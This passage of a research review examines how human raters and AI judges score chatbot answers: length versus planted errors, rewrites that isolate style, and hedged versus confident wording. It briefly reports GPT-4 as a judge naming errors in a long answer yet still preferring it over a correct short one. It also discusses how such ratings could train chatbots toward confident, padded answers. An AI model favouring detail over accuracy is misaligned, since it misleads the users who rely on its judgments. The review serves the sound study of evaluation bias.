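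Halving the length of a correct answer lowered its score by 121 points among the crowd and 133 among the educated raters. Adding several major errors instead lowered it by 66 points among the crowd and 270 among the educated raters, about four times as much.

The size of these drops depends on the starting point. Major errors lowered the crowd's ratings of short answers by only 33 points, half as much as for long ones. Across both lengths, major errors lowered the crowd's ratings by an average of 50 points, and across all six kinds of content, halving the length lowered them by an average of 92. The educated raters' averages are 234 and 154. If these averages replace the individual ratings, a long answer with major errors has an expected score against a short correct one of 56% with the crowd and 39% with the educated raters. The crowd still favors the long answer, and the educated raters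 still favor the short one, though less strongly.

An average loss of 92 points means the crowd gave the longer of two otherwise similar answers an expected score of about 63%. Ordinary comparisons of AI answers give a similar figure. In *PARIKSHA* (2024), a large study of multilingual answers, people picked the longer answer slightly more often than AI judges did, and the AI judges picked it around 60% of the time when the answers differed by 40 to 100 words. The preference was weaker for larger differences.

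Careless voting can't fully explain the difference between the two groups. If some crowd raters clicked at random, all the crowd's ratings would move toward 1000, and the penalties for brevity and for errors would shrink in the same proportion. Judging by the average ratings, the crowd penalized brevity about three fifths as much as the educated raters did, but major errors only about one fifth as much. People who skim would be likely to rate this way, because they can see how long an answer is without reading it. The crowd rated even its least favored kind of long answer, the one full of grammatical mistakes, above its most favored kind of short answer.

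Wu and Aji state in their abstract, including in the version published at a conference in January 2025, that answers with factual errors are rated higher than answers that are too short or contain grammatical errors. The crowd's ratings support the claim about grammar only weakly, with long answers containing major factual errors rated 10 points above long answers with bad grammar. The educated raters favored the accurate answers with bad grammar by 216 points.

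### When preferring the longer answer is reasonable

If a user asks how to cope with stress, eight good suggestions may be more useful than four, and one invented name among them may do little harm. Wu and Aji also point out that their criteria included level of detail, so raters who rewarded longer answers were partly following instructions.

This defence depends on how many errors the long answer contains and how much harm they do. Suppose a long answer makes eight claims and a short, correct one makes four, and that a reader gains one unit from each true claim and loses c units from each false one. With one error, the long answer is worth 7 − c, which beats the short answer's 4 if a false claim does less than three times as much harm as a true one does good. With three errors, it is worth 5 − 3c and wins only if a false claim does less than a third as much harm as a true one does good.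 A wrong middle name might do that little harm, but advice to drink ten cups of coffee a day can't.

The next table shows the expected score of a long answer against a short correct one, calculated from the published ratings. It includes two AI judges from 2023, GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude-1.

| Errors in the long answer | Crowd | Educated raters | GPT-4 | Claude-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67% | 68% | 90% | 82% |
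| One minor | 65% | 65% | 86% | 77% |
| Several minor | 59% | 49% | 65% | 68% |
| Several major | 58% | 31% | 21% | 40% |

The educated raters' scores fell roughly as expected as the errors became more numerous or more serious. These raters accepted one small error in exchange for more information, had no preference between the long and short answers at about three small errors, and preferred the short answer when the errors were serious. The crowd raters' scores barely changed with the errors, and they rated answers with major errors almost the same as answers with an equal number of minor ones.

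The last two columns are mainly of historical interest, because both AI judges are now obsolete and GPT-4 was judging text that it had largely written itself. The two judges responded to major errors much more than the crowd did, but they also had the strongest preference for length. GPT-4 had to explain its votes, and in some cases it named the errors in a long answer and still preferred it to the short correct one, putting detail above accuracy. The human raters gave no explanations, so it is unknown whether any of them did the same.

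Because GPT-4 wrote each version from scratch, the experiment can't separate the effects of length and content. Testing whether raters like length itself would require a 100-word answer that contains no more information than the 50-word one.

### How firm the ratings are

Each kind of answer appeared in 880 of the crowd's comparisons. If the votes were independent, the gap between two crowd ratings would have a standard error of about 15 points, by a rough calculation. The 55-point lead of the long, wrong answers would then be clearly different from zero, and their expected score would plausibly be between 54% and 62%.

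But those 880 votes cover only 40 texts of each kind, and the texts differ in more than length and errors. The crowd rated short answers with one minor error 32 points above short answers with none. An error can hardly have improved them, so the gap must come from chance or from other differences between the texts. If these can move a rating by 30 points, the 55-point lead of long answers with major errors over short correct ones is less secure than it would seem from the number of votes. Against the short answers with one minor error, those long answers have an expected score of just 53%.

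The educated raters' figures are much less precise. Each kind of answer appeared in about 33 of their 200 comparisons, and in at least 28. Wu and Aji consider this enough because the US Chess Federation regards 25 games as sufficient to assess a player, but the standard error of a gap between two ratings here is about 60 points. The long, wrong answers' 137-point deficit is a little over two standard errors, so their expected score could be between roughly a fifth and a half. The deficit would probably have grown with more votes, because a rating that starts at 1000 moves only about four fifths of the way to its final level in 33 comparisons.

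The difference between the groups is better supported than either group's result alone. Major errors lowered a long answer's score by 204 points more with the educated raters than with the crowd, a gap of more than three standard errors. The cause is less certain. Wu and Aji took the result as a reason to stop using crowd raters, but their two groups differed in more than education. The educated raters were a small dedicated team who spent about two minutes on each comparison, while a crowd rater could finish in little more than 20 seconds. Paying crowd raters to spend longer might have narrowed the gap.

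Individual votes agreed poorly. The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two judges agree only as often as chance would produce and 1 when they always agree:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.08 between the crowd and the educated raters. If chance alone would produce 40% agreement, that means they agreed about 45% of the time. Kappa was 0.11 between the crowd and GPT-4, and 0.51 between GPT-4 and Claude-1. Some disagreement is natural because many of the pairs were close in quality. A single vote from either human group is very weak evidence about which answer is better, but averages over hundreds of noisy votes can still be informative.

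### Scoring accuracy separately

Wu and Aji suspected that a single overall vote hides errors, because raters have to weigh accuracy against everything else. In a second experiment, raters voted three times on each pair, choosing which answer was more accurate, which was more helpful and which was better written. They could also call the two answers exactly equal on any of these. Wu and Aji then calculated separate Elo ratings for accuracy, helpfulness and writing.

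Comparing a long answer that contains planted errors with a short correct one helps test whether raters prefer style to truth. A rater who notices the errors but values the detail should rate the long answer as more helpful and less accurate. If the crowd had been doing this, it would have shown in their accuracy ratings.

When the crowd rated answers on accuracy alone, long answers with several major errors scored about 1030 and short correct answers scored 963, which gives the long answers an expected score of about 60% against the short correct ones. Short answers with several major errors scored 955, almost the same as short correct ones. The crowd rated all six kinds of long answer as more accurate than any of the six short kinds, although extra length, if anything, leaves more room for mistakes.

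Most crowd raters therefore can't have been knowingly giving up accuracy for detail. Either they missed the errors, or their general impression of an answer influenced how they judged it on every question. Hosking and colleagues saw something similar to the second possibility when their raters reported factual errors in answers that were merely off-topic. The three questions appeared on one screen, which makes the second possibility more likely and also allowed hurried raters to click the same side three times.

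The educated raters did distinguish between answers by accuracy. They rated short correct answers at 1040 and short answers with major errors at 787, which gives the correct answers an expected score of 81% against the flawed ones. When judging helpfulness, they preferred longer answers more strongly than the crowd did. These results fit raters who notice errors and also like detail.

Asking separate questions helped GPT-4 most. In the overall vote, it gave long answers with several minor errors an expected score of 65% against short correct ones, but only 28% when it judged accuracy alone. The improvement depended partly on putting each question in its own prompt. With separate prompts, GPT-4 rated short correct answers as more accurate than long ones with one minor error, but it reversed that order when one prompt asked for all three judgments. If length can influence a model's accuracy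 judgments this way, a company collecting accuracy ratings from people might do well to have a different person answer each question.

### Do raters care once they notice?

No later experiment appears to have planted errors and varied length in the same set of answers, so nobody has measured again, with current models, how far added length offsets errors in people's ratings. But researchers have continued to plant errors and record how people react, and several of their designs help to distinguish people who miss an error from those who notice it but don't mind.

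Nahar, Seo and colleagues (2024), in *Fakes of Varying Shades*, showed 419 Prolific participants 18 answers each. A third of the answers were correct, a third had minor fabrications and a third had major ones. In one example, the minor fabrication changed the colour white to a pale violet, while the major one changed it to neon green and added that this was a closely guarded secret of space agencies. Participants could like, dislike or share each answer, and then scored its accuracy from 1 to 5. They liked 71% of the correct answers, 52% of those with minor errors and 34% of those with major ones.

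Participants liked accurate answers more often, even though they hadn't yet reached the accuracy question for that answer. But they marked only 29% of the minor errors and 53% of the major ones as inaccurate, although the major fabrications were supposed to be noticeable. Those who spotted an error mostly withheld their like, and likes were more closely related to perceived accuracy when the errors were worse.

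In a follow-up, *Catch Me if You Search*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when checking becomes easier. They gave 560 people correct and flawed answers from three models. One group saw only the answers, a second also saw the top three Google results for each question, and a third had to run a search themselves. The table shows the average accuracy scores on a scale from 1 to 5.

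| Group | Correct | Minor errors | Major errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 3.98 | 3.66 | 3.01 |
| Search results supplied | 3.99 | 3.37 | 2.65 |
| Own search | 4.16 | 3.42 | 2.63 |

A minor error lowered the score by about a third of a point when participants had no search results, by 0.62 points when they were given results, and by 0.74 when they did their own searches. The answers were identical in all three groups, so their style can't explain the difference. About nine in ten sets of search results contained a correct answer, so participants without them were evidently willing to mark these answers down but lacked the information to do it. However, participants were scoring accuracy rather than overall quality, and raters free to choose their own criteria might give the same error less weight.

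The largest of these experiments suggests that people can almost completely miss even serious errors. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, showed each of 5,151 American adults one chatbot answer, either correct or deliberately wrong, for at least 30 seconds. The wrong answers contained advice to water a snake plant every day and keep it in direct sunlight, an acceleration calculated by multiplying force by mass, or a starting dose of a blood-pressure drug that was five times too high. They were about as long as the correct ones.

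Participants rated the correct answers 3.78 out of 5 for accuracy and the wrong ones 3.63. At that difference, a random person who saw a correct answer would give a higher rating than a random person who saw a wrong one about 55% of the time, counting ties as half. Warren and colleagues then told participants whether the answer was right and asked how much they would trust the chatbot. In the same comparison, the person who saw a correct answer would give the higher trust rating about 91% of the time.

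So people do care about the truth when they know it, at least when deciding whether to trust a source. The experiment somewhat exaggerates this, because the final question reminded participants whether the answer had been right, and few people will say they trust a chatbot immediately after reading that it misled them. Participants also never had to choose between a detailed wrong answer and a brief correct one.

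### Choosing an answer known to be false

Raters in one study usually chose a false answer even though they had been warned about it. In *Fool Me, Fool Me*, Bar-Or Nirman, Weizman and Azaria (2024) asked people on Mechanical Turk to choose between two ChatGPT answers about recent events that the model couldn't know about. The instructions explained that ChatGPT admitted this in one answer and gave false information in the other. Participants chose the false answer in 247 of 355 comparisons (70%). In a second run, they did so 68% of the time, and then had to decide whether a sentence from their chosen answer was true. Those who had chosen the false answer got this right 85% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, so most were paying attention.

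This is the best evidence that some raters put other things above truth, but they faced a different choice from the raters in Wu and Aji's study. The honest answer here admitted ignorance and gave no information about the event, whereas Wu and Aji's short answers were correct and complete enough to be useful. Someone who finds an admission of ignorance unsatisfying may still prefer a brief true answer to a false one. Participants may also have judged the texts as pieces of writing, since they didn't need the information. In their feedback, they rated accuracy as more important than a confident but inaccurate answer.

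The researchers also report that in the second run, participants with graduate degrees chose the honest answer in 37 of 44 comparisons, while those with bachelor's degrees did so about a quarter of the time. This looks similar to the difference between Wu and Aji's two groups, but the 44 comparisons came from about nine people, since each participant made five choices, and there was no relationship with education in the first run.

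### Raters who know the subject

Medical specialists provide a stronger test of expertise than people with master's degrees in unrelated fields. *Preferred, Not Safer* (Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues, 2026) reports 26,804 comparisons in which more than 736 clinicians chose between answers to clinical questions. Any errors in the answers were made by the models, not planted by researchers. In 5,168 of the comparisons, the same clinician had also scored both answers for accuracy, harmlessness and other qualities.

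Clinicians chose the answer with the higher accuracy score in 61% of the comparisons and the one with the lower score in only 2.1%. The scores were equal in the rest. So when clinicians saw a difference in accuracy, they picked the more accurate answer about 97% of the time. This suggests that experts rarely prefer an answer they know is less accurate because it is longer or better written.

Length may still matter when clinicians see no difference in accuracy, as happened in more than a third of the comparisons. The winning answers were longer on average. Elhassan and colleagues also tested how well different features predict the choices, using a measure of fit on which 0 means no better than guessing. Accuracy and harmlessness together reached 0.55. Length, clarity and completeness reached 0.59, and all the features combined reached 0.73. The researchers call length, clarity and completeness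 surface features, but the label is questionable for completeness, since an answer that leaves out a warning sign can harm a patient.

The clinicians' accuracy scores don't account for errors the clinicians overlooked, and clinicians may score an answer generously when they have just chosen it. A natural follow-up to Wu and Aji's experiment would give specialists long answers with planted errors and short correct ones, which would show how often they miss errors.

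## Do raters still prefer long or technical answers when only the style is rewritten?

In the main experiment on this question, raters did not prefer long or technical answers. Bharadwaj and colleagues had a model produce longer and shorter versions of the same answers, as well as technical and plain versions. A majority of raters chose the longer version in only 34% of pairs and the technical version in only 21%. However, lawyers chose the weaker of two legal documents much more often when another team made it longer. The results may differ because of what the extra words contained or how carefully people read them.

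### Why the method needs two rewrites

A model that rewrites an answer to add one feature usually changes other things too. Reber and colleagues noticed that GPT-4o nearly always corrected typos, whatever feature they had asked it to change. People may therefore prefer a rewrite to the original even if they don't care about the added feature.

Their method, RATE, therefore compares two rewrites with each other. Bharadwaj and colleagues applied it to length in four steps:

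1. GPT-4o answers a user's question.
2. GPT-4o makes the answer longer, with an instruction to change nothing else.
3. GPT-4o makes the longer answer shorter, again with an instruction to change nothing else.
4. Raters compare the long answer from step 2 with the short answer from step 3, and never see the original.

Suppose a rater would give the original answer a score of s, the extra length adds f points, and the corrections that come with any rewriting add w points. Then

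long rewrite = s + f + w

short rewrite = s + w.

The difference between the long rewrite and the original is f + w, where f is the effect of length and w is the effect of being rewritten. The difference between the two rewrites is f alone.

Reber and colleagues tested the method on a feature that should not matter, whether a film review starts with a vowel. They added typos only to reviews that did. A reward model gave one of these reviews a score of −7.6. GPT-4o rewrote it to start with a consonant and also fixed the typos, and the score rose to −5.6. This comparison alone would suggest that starting with a vowel lowers the score by two points. GPT-4o then rewrote the review to start with a vowel again, without the typos, and the score stayed at −5.6. Across all the reviews, the effect estimated from one rewrite moved further from zero as the researchers added more typos, while the effect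 estimated from two rewrites stayed close to zero.

The method assumes that the rewriter makes the same unwanted changes in both directions, and that those changes affect the score equally whether or not the feature is present. Correcting typos fits the first assumption well, but lengthening a text may not. The longer version of the answer about exercise, for example, also gained facts and harder words. If GPT-4o adds these when it lengthens an answer and removes them when it shortens one, they don't cancel out, and the two versions differ in content and vocabulary as well as length.

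### What the raters chose

Bharadwaj and colleagues studied five features:

- length
- structure, such as numbered lists
- jargon
- sycophancy, meaning excessive agreement with the user
- vagueness, meaning that an answer touches on many points without explaining any of them

The researchers collected human judgments on 100 pairs for each feature. The questions for length, structure and jargon were single English sentences from the public Chatbot Arena. For sycophancy, the researchers generated questions that express an opinion, such as that modern art is "just lazy".

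Three people judged each pair, with ties allowed, and the majority decided the result. Crowd raters from Prolific judged the pairs for four of the features. Three of the authors judged the vagueness pairs, because these were mostly about research on language processing. Their verdicts don't show what ordinary raters think of vague answers.

| Feature | Pairs with a clear majority | How often the version with more of the feature won |
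|---|---|---|
| Structure | 95 | about 90% |
| Sycophancy | 85 | about 50% |
| Length | 89 | 33.7% |
| Jargon | 91 | 20.9% |

The result for length is about three standard errors below 50%, and the result for jargon is about five and a half below, so chance is unlikely to explain either. Reward models in the same study rated the longer version higher far more often than people did.

Counting majorities makes people's preferences look stronger than they were. If three raters vote independently and each has a 39% chance of choosing the longer answer, the majority will choose it about 34% of the time. For jargon, a 29% chance per rater would produce the 21% in the table. The published agreement rate also implies that all three raters agreed on only about 14 of the 89 length pairs, so a sizeable minority of the votes probably went to the longer answer.

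Bharadwaj and colleagues report an average correlation of −0.12 between the five features and people's choices, where 0 would mean no relationship. This average isn't very informative, because it combines a strong preference for structure with a strong preference against jargon.

The result for jargon also depends on how the researchers made the two versions. They asked GPT-4o to write one for a "technically proficient audience" and to rewrite it in simple language for non-experts. Most crowd raters are presumably non-experts. Specialists might have chosen differently, and a few technical terms in an otherwise ordinary answer might not have bothered anyone.

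This may be why the result seems to conflict with the experiment by Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, in which raters gave answers in complex language slightly higher quality scores than ordinary ones. Their models wrote each answer from scratch, so the complex answers could also have contained more useful material.

### How a feature can win in ordinary data and lose in isolation

Bharadwaj and colleagues also counted the same features in ordinary preference data, using 2,500 pairs of answers from Skywork, a collection that developers use to train reward models. They treated the recorded preferences as human choices. When only one answer in a pair had a list structure, that answer was preferred 65.5% of the time. When only one had jargon, it was preferred 54.4% of the time. Structure also did well in the rewriting experiment, but jargon did badly there despite its slight advantage in the ordinary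 data.

Both results for jargon can be true of the same people. Imagine 100 pairs in which one answer is technical and the other is plain. The technical answer is more thorough in 70 pairs, perhaps because stronger models wrote more of the technical answers, and less thorough in the other 30. Raters choose it in 70% of the first group and 20% of the second, so it wins 49 + 6 = 55 of the 100 pairs. But under the Bradley–Terry formula, the same raters would choose it only about 43% of the time if the two answers were equally thorough, which means they dislike jargon but often accept it to get a more thorough answer.

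Confounding of this kind may not explain the whole drop from 54.4% to 20.9%. The two sets of pairs had different questions and different judges, and GPT-4o decided which answers in the ordinary data contained jargon. Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that isolating a feature also makes it more noticeable. A rater can more easily see that hard words are unnecessary when the other answer makes the same points in much simpler words.

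### Did the raters dislike length, or padding?

If length alone doesn't appeal to raters, earlier experiments such as Wu and Aji's may have measured a preference for content. Bharadwaj and colleagues told GPT-4o to lengthen answers and change nothing else, which left it little to add, so many of the longer versions were probably padded. Reber and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about reward models. Several leading models seemed to reward length strongly in a simple comparison of long and short answers, but the effect was much smaller with two rewrites. They suggest that the simple comparison may be the main source of the apparent "length bias" in reward models.

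But the longer versions in the human experiment also contained more than padding. In the exercise example, the added facts should have helped the longer version, while phrases such as "muscular fortification" should have hurt it, given how raters responded to jargon. The 34% reflects all these changes, and a longer version in clear, simple sentences might have done better.

The raters may also have been unusually careful. They had approval rates of at least 99% on Prolific and had passed Prolific's test for people who work on AI tasks. Each could judge at most three pairs per feature. They earned a dollar for about four minutes' work, while Wu and Aji's crowd could vote after 20 seconds. They also had to explain each choice in writing, and the researchers warned in the instructions that they would not accept submissions that lacked detail or care.

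Having to give a reason could change which answer raters chose, as well as make them choose more carefully. When the longer answer adds little, "it says the same thing in fewer words" is easier to defend than "it looks more thorough", so raters who would normally choose the longer answer on impression might have switched. The raters still overwhelmingly chose structured answers, so careful reading and written reasons did not remove every preference for style. Comparing these choices with those of a second group that saw the same pairs but didn't have to explain its choices would show how much the requirement mattered.

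If raters value the content that usually comes with length, true and relevant details should raise a wrong answer's ratings, but repetition shouldn't. If these raters rejected padding only because they were careful, repetition might still raise a wrong answer's ratings among hurried raters. The experiment can't settle this or show whether length or jargon makes errors harder to notice, because the researchers didn't plant errors in any of the answers.

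### What other length comparisons found

Prolific's *The State of HUMAINE* describes a project in which people talk to two unnamed models and choose between them. In 49,383 votes, with data through June 2026, more verbose answers were slightly less likely to win. An answer one standard deviation more verbose than its rival had 0.94 times the odds of winning, which would turn an even chance into about 48%. The figure was 0.96 after adjusting for the models' overall strength. Prolific concludes that people reward the information in an answer rather than its word count.

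These figures seem hard to reconcile with arena results such as the 72% win rate for longer answers in *RSI Arena*. One possible reason is that Prolific used an AI model to score verbosity, and the model might not call a long answer verbose if the detail is useful. The score would then measure padding more than length. The votes are also observational, and Prolific has a commercial interest in showing that the people it recruits have good judgment.

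Another way to control for length is to compare answers of similar length. In *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, Hu, Song and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 write concise and detailed answers to 805 requests. They asked 25 people with expertise in language models to compare these with ordinary GPT-4 answers, and then with GPT-4 answers from the same length band. The table shows how often people preferred the concise or detailed answer.

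| Answer | Against an ordinary answer | Against one from the same length band |
|---|---|---|
| Concise | 10.8% | 29.6% |
| Detailed | 61.6% | 56.0% |

Matching the lengths cut the gap between concise and detailed answers from about 51 points to 26. Concise answers may still have lost partly because the matching was loose. Each length band was 200 words wide, and answers in the shortest band averaged 146 words, so a very brief answer could still be compared with one several times as long.

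Hu and colleagues argue that length matters because longer answers usually contain more information. The human results are compatible with this but don't prove it, because the shorter comparison answers presumably also contained less information. A more direct test kept the information the same by pasting an answer three times in a row. The repeated version lost to the original more often than it won, but the judge was GPT-4, so the result is only weak evidence about human raters.

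The strongest evidence that length can sway people comes from the follow-up in which Yang and colleagues lengthened the weaker documents and had lawyers judge again. They aimed to make each weaker document longer than the best one, which they called "excellent", by as much as it had been shorter. If the excellent document had 1,000 words and the weaker one 700, the new version of the weaker one would have about 1,300.

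Twelve lawyers judged 300 of these new pairs, having already judged the original versions. The excellent document had won 70.3% of the original comparisons but won only 43.7% of the new ones. To estimate how much of the original advantage went with length, Yang and colleagues split the win rates into a part for length, L, and a part for everything else, Q:

before = 50% + Q + L

after = 50% + Q − L.

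Solving these equations gives 13.3 percentage points for L and 7.0 for Q. About two thirds of the excellent documents' original 20-point advantage was therefore associated with length, and their expected win rate against documents of equal length is about 57%. The estimate for L is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.7 to 20.5 points.

The calculation assumes that only length changed, but the extra words may contain useful analysis. The model wrote the new documents from scratch, whereas Bharadwaj and colleagues' rewriter started from an existing answer. The lawyers' choices therefore don't contradict the finding that people dislike padding.

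The original comparisons suggest that the lawyers used length as a shortcut. The better document won 64.0% of the time when the lengths differed by less than about 340 words and 65.7% when they differed by more than about 960. If the lawyers had been rewarding the extra analysis, a larger difference in length should usually have brought a clearly larger advantage, although the value of additional detail may level off.

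The lawyers also worked quickly. The typical comparison in the original study took 1.92 minutes, but in half of the pairs, one document was longer by about 600 words or more. Reading 600 words at 250 words a minute takes 2.4 minutes. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the lawyers may have been this fast partly because they took shortcuts, such as choosing the longer document. Bharadwaj and colleagues' raters had about twice as long to compare answers to one-sentence questions, so they had a much better chance of noticing when the extra words added nothing.

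## How much does an answer lose by expressing doubt?

Expressing doubt makes people much less likely to rely on an answer, but it apparently has a much smaller effect when they vote on the answer's quality. Zhou and colleagues found that people chose to look up about 90% of trivia answers that began with a hedge, but relied on nearly 90% of those that began with a strengthener or with neither. In existing preference data, texts with a hedge won only about 9% less often than plain texts, and texts with a strengthener won no more often than plain ones. Confident wording may therefore help an answer mainly because it leaves out expressions of doubt.

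### Relying on an opening phrase

Zhou and colleagues first tested the opening phrases without the answers. They asked 25 people in the United States 106 questions each, mostly about capitals that few of them would know. Participants saw only the beginning of a reply from an AI agent called Marvin, such as "I think it's...". They had little except this phrase to go on when they said whether they would rely on Marvin's answer or look it up later.

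Participants relied on 89% of strengtheners, 86% of plain statements and 9.5% of hedges. Individual phrases varied widely.

| Opening phrase | Participants who relied on it |
|---|---|
| I'm not sure, maybe it's | 4% |
| Maybe it's | 16% |
| I think it's | 44% |
| I'm pretty sure it's | 52% |
| I believe it's | 64% |
| I'm sure it's | 88% |
| I'm 100% certain it's | 96% |

Each percentage comes from 25 decisions, so one person accounts for four points. The order of the phrases in the middle could easily change, but the difference between the top and the bottom is reliable. Most of the phrases near the top of the full table express doubt twice, as "I'm not sure, maybe it's" does, and the 90% figure mainly describes these emphatic hedges. A mild hedge such as "I think it's" put off only about half of the participants.

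Participants in this experiment also only had to say that they would look an answer up, without actually doing it. Someone who has to stop work and open a search engine might accept more of the answers that express doubt.

*Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou, 2025), a follow-up, found that people relied on answers with strengtheners less than 90% of the time, even in English. Its participants were 45 bilingual speakers each of French, German and Japanese, who did a similar task half in English and half in their other language. They relied on these answers 66% of the time in English, 55% in French, 62% in German and 79% in Japanese.

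Participants also relied on hedged answers more often in Japanese than in English. Rathi and colleagues point out that Japanese speakers hedge routinely, which would make a hedge weaker evidence of doubt. However, participants relied more on confidently phrased answers in Japanese too, so they may have trusted the Japanese answers more for some other reason.

### Fifty rounds with feedback

In the other experiments by Zhou and colleagues, participants saw Marvin's complete answers and learned after each round whether they had decided well. They gained a point for relying on a correct answer, lost a point for relying on a wrong one, and scored zero for looking the answer up. Half of the 50 answers were wrong. Each version had 25 new participants. The researchers excluded the lowest-scoring fifth to remove people who weren't trying, which probably makes the remaining participants look somewhat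 more skilful than ordinary users.

In the calibrated version, every correct answer had a strengthener and every wrong one had a hedge. Participants made the right decision 97% of the time, and after about 20 rounds they followed the wording almost perfectly.

In the first 20 rounds, the overconfident version put strengtheners on five wrong answers, and participants relied on these 73% of the time. The scoring made this reasonable, although Zhou and colleagues describe it as overreliance. About 66% of the confident answers in those rounds were correct, which fits ten correct and five wrong. Relying on all fifteen would have earned 10 − 5 = 5 points, while looking them all up would have earned none. The best policy for someone who didn't know the capitals was to trust every confident answer and look up every hedged one. That policy gives the right decision in 15 of 20 rounds, or 75%, and participants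 averaged 76%.

The harm is clearer in the last 30 rounds. Confident answers were again always correct and hedged ones always wrong, yet participants made the right decision only 86% of the time. If half of the answers were correct and participants relied on 9% of the hedged ones, the rate Zhou and colleagues report for this version, they must have looked up about a fifth of the confident ones. The five earlier confident mistakes had apparently made them wary of confident wording in general.

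Misplaced doubt did not cause the same lasting damage. In the underconfident version, the AI hedged five correct answers in the first 20 rounds. Participants made the right decision 66% of the time in those rounds and 98% of the time afterwards.

### Votes in existing preference data

These experiments measured reliance, not quality scores, so they can't show how raters would vote. To learn how they vote, Zhou and colleagues searched four public collections of preference data for hedges and strengtheners. The collections cover web-based answers, summaries, general instructions, and conversations rated for helpfulness and harmlessness.

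| Phrase in the text | Chosen texts | Rejected texts |
|---|---|---|
| Hedge | 4.47% | 5.02% |
| Strengthener | 2.72% | 2.95% |

Hedging and strengthening phrases were both slightly more common in the rejected texts. In direct comparisons, raters chose hedged texts 9% less often than plain ones and 8% less often than strengthened ones. They also chose plain texts 9% more often than strengthened ones. On this evidence, the penalty for hedging is small. A hedged text would win roughly 46% of its comparisons with plain texts if the 9% is a gap in percentage points, or roughly 48% if it is a relative difference.

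These three results don't fit a single ranking. If plain texts beat both other kinds by the same margin, hedged and strengthened texts should win about equally often against each other, but the strengthened ones won more often. Presumably each comparison involves different questions and answers. The texts also differ in far more than a phrase, because nobody matched them. One of the common hedges on the researchers' list is "I cannot provide a definitive answer", which often means the user gets no answer. Raters who reject such a text may dislike its lack of content rather than its tone.

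One of the four collections is called "Synthetic Instruct GPT Pairwise", which suggests that machines supplied at least part of it, so the preferences may not all be human. The 9% is best read as an association in mixed data. Adding a hedge to an otherwise identical answer could have a larger or smaller effect.

### Penalising doubt and rewarding certainty

An experiment that compares only hesitant answers with assertive ones can't show how much an answer loses by expressing doubt. If the assertive answers score ten points higher, raters may have deducted ten points for doubt, added ten for certainty, or done some of each. To separate the two effects, the experiment must also include plain answers that express neither doubt nor added certainty.

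If raters only penalise doubt, a wrong answer that claims certainty has an advantage over a correct one only when the correct one hedges. If raters only reward certainty, the wrong answer has the same advantage over a plain correct answer as over a hedged one. Training on these ratings would reward a chatbot for dropping hedges in the first case and for adding claims of certainty in the second.

Hedging lowers reliance by about 77 points, while strengtheners raise it by about 3. In the preference data, hedged texts do slightly worse than plain ones, and texts with strengtheners do no better than plain ones. The quality scores collected by Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo follow a similar pattern, with hesitant answers lowest and assertive ones only slightly above the baseline. Factuality judgments may work differently. When Park, Deng and colleagues changed the tone of explanations, the hedged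 version raised the share of people reporting an error by 3.4 points compared with the neutral version, and the confident version lowered it by 6.5. Strengtheners might therefore keep people from noticing some errors without making an answer more popular.

People rely on an answer much more when it is stated plainly than when it expresses doubt, but adding "I'm certain" increases their reliance little further. A wrong answer therefore gets nearly the full advantage from the plain statements that chatbots produce by default. The word "assertiveness" obscures this because it suggests that every step towards certainty has a similar effect. A study's summary can use "assertive" for either a plain statement or an explicit claim of certainty, and the result is hard to apply without knowing which.

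### Hedges on medical answers

Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) tested hedges on longer, more realistic answers in *I'm Not Sure, But*. Their 404 participants on Mechanical Turk answered eight yes-or-no medical questions whose answers most people would not know, using any resources they liked. Three of the four groups also saw answers attributed to a fictional AI search engine. The researchers took these answers from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing in July 2023, choosing four right answers and four wrong ones.

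The first group saw AI answers without hedges. In the second group, half of the answers began with a first-person hedge such as "I'm not sure, but it seems to me". In the third, half began with an impersonal hedge such as "It's not clear, but it seems like". The answers were otherwise the same for all three groups. The fourth group saw no AI answers.

| Measure | No hedges | First-person | Impersonal | No AI |
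|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gave the same answer as the AI | 80.9% | 74.8% | 77.6% | 58.4% |
| Confidence in the AI's answer (1 to 5) | 3.95 | 3.66 | 3.80 | – |
| Gave the correct answer | 63.9% | 72.8% | 67.9% | 74.2% |

Two groups saw AI answers with hedges, but only the one that saw first-person hedges differed significantly from the group that saw answers without hedges. People who saw first-person hedges agreed with the AI less often, had less confidence in it and gave more correct answers themselves. They were also less willing to use the system in future, so a company that adds honest hedges might lose users.

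Expressing doubt lowered agreement by only about six points, compared with 77 points for reliance on trivia answers. The participants in the agreement experiment saw a full answer with linked sources and could search the web. Only half of the answers in a group had hedges, so the group averages understate the effect of hedging.

The hedges improved accuracy by prompting people to check the answers, even though the researchers had placed them at random and they gave no clue about which answers were wrong. In the first-person group, participants did their own search for 34% of hedged answers and 23% of unhedged ones. Checking helped in this experiment because the AI was wrong half the time and people without the AI did better than people with it. If the AI were nearly always right, the extra checking would mostly waste time.

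The two kinds of hedge also seem to have worked differently. Kim and colleagues report how often participants answered correctly when the AI was wrong. In the group that saw no hedges, they did so 33% of the time. In the impersonal group, the figure was also 33% for unhedged answers but 48% for hedged ones, so the doubt affected only the answers it was attached to. In the first-person group, it was 44% for unhedged answers and 52% for hedged ones. Seeing "I'm not sure" a few times may have made people more careful with all of the system's answers. This breakdown was exploratory, and there is considerable uncertainty around each figure.

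The researchers also removed 252 of 656 responses under rules they had set in advance to keep out bots and careless workers. The remaining participants are probably more attentive than typical crowd raters.

### Hedges that mark mistakes and hedges that don't

Random hedges can only make people more careful in general, but a hedge that appears on the wrong answers should do more. *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) tested how much more, using recordings of a puzzle game. In the game, a person describes a piece and an AI model, GPT-4.1, places it on a board the person can't see. A description such as "the pink piece" may fit several pieces, and the model often chose the wrong one.

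The researchers showed the recordings to 210 people in the United Kingdom. At selected points, participants judged whether the model had placed the right piece and chose whether to accept the move, undo it, ask about it or give a clearer instruction. The model was right only about 36% of the time. Each participant saw one of five versions.

| Version | Accepted correct moves | Accepted wrong moves |
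|---|---|---|
| Original message | 79.0% | 78.3% |
| Precise description of the piece added | 78.6% | 57.1% |
| Description, with hedges only on wrong moves | 73.7% | 36.4% |
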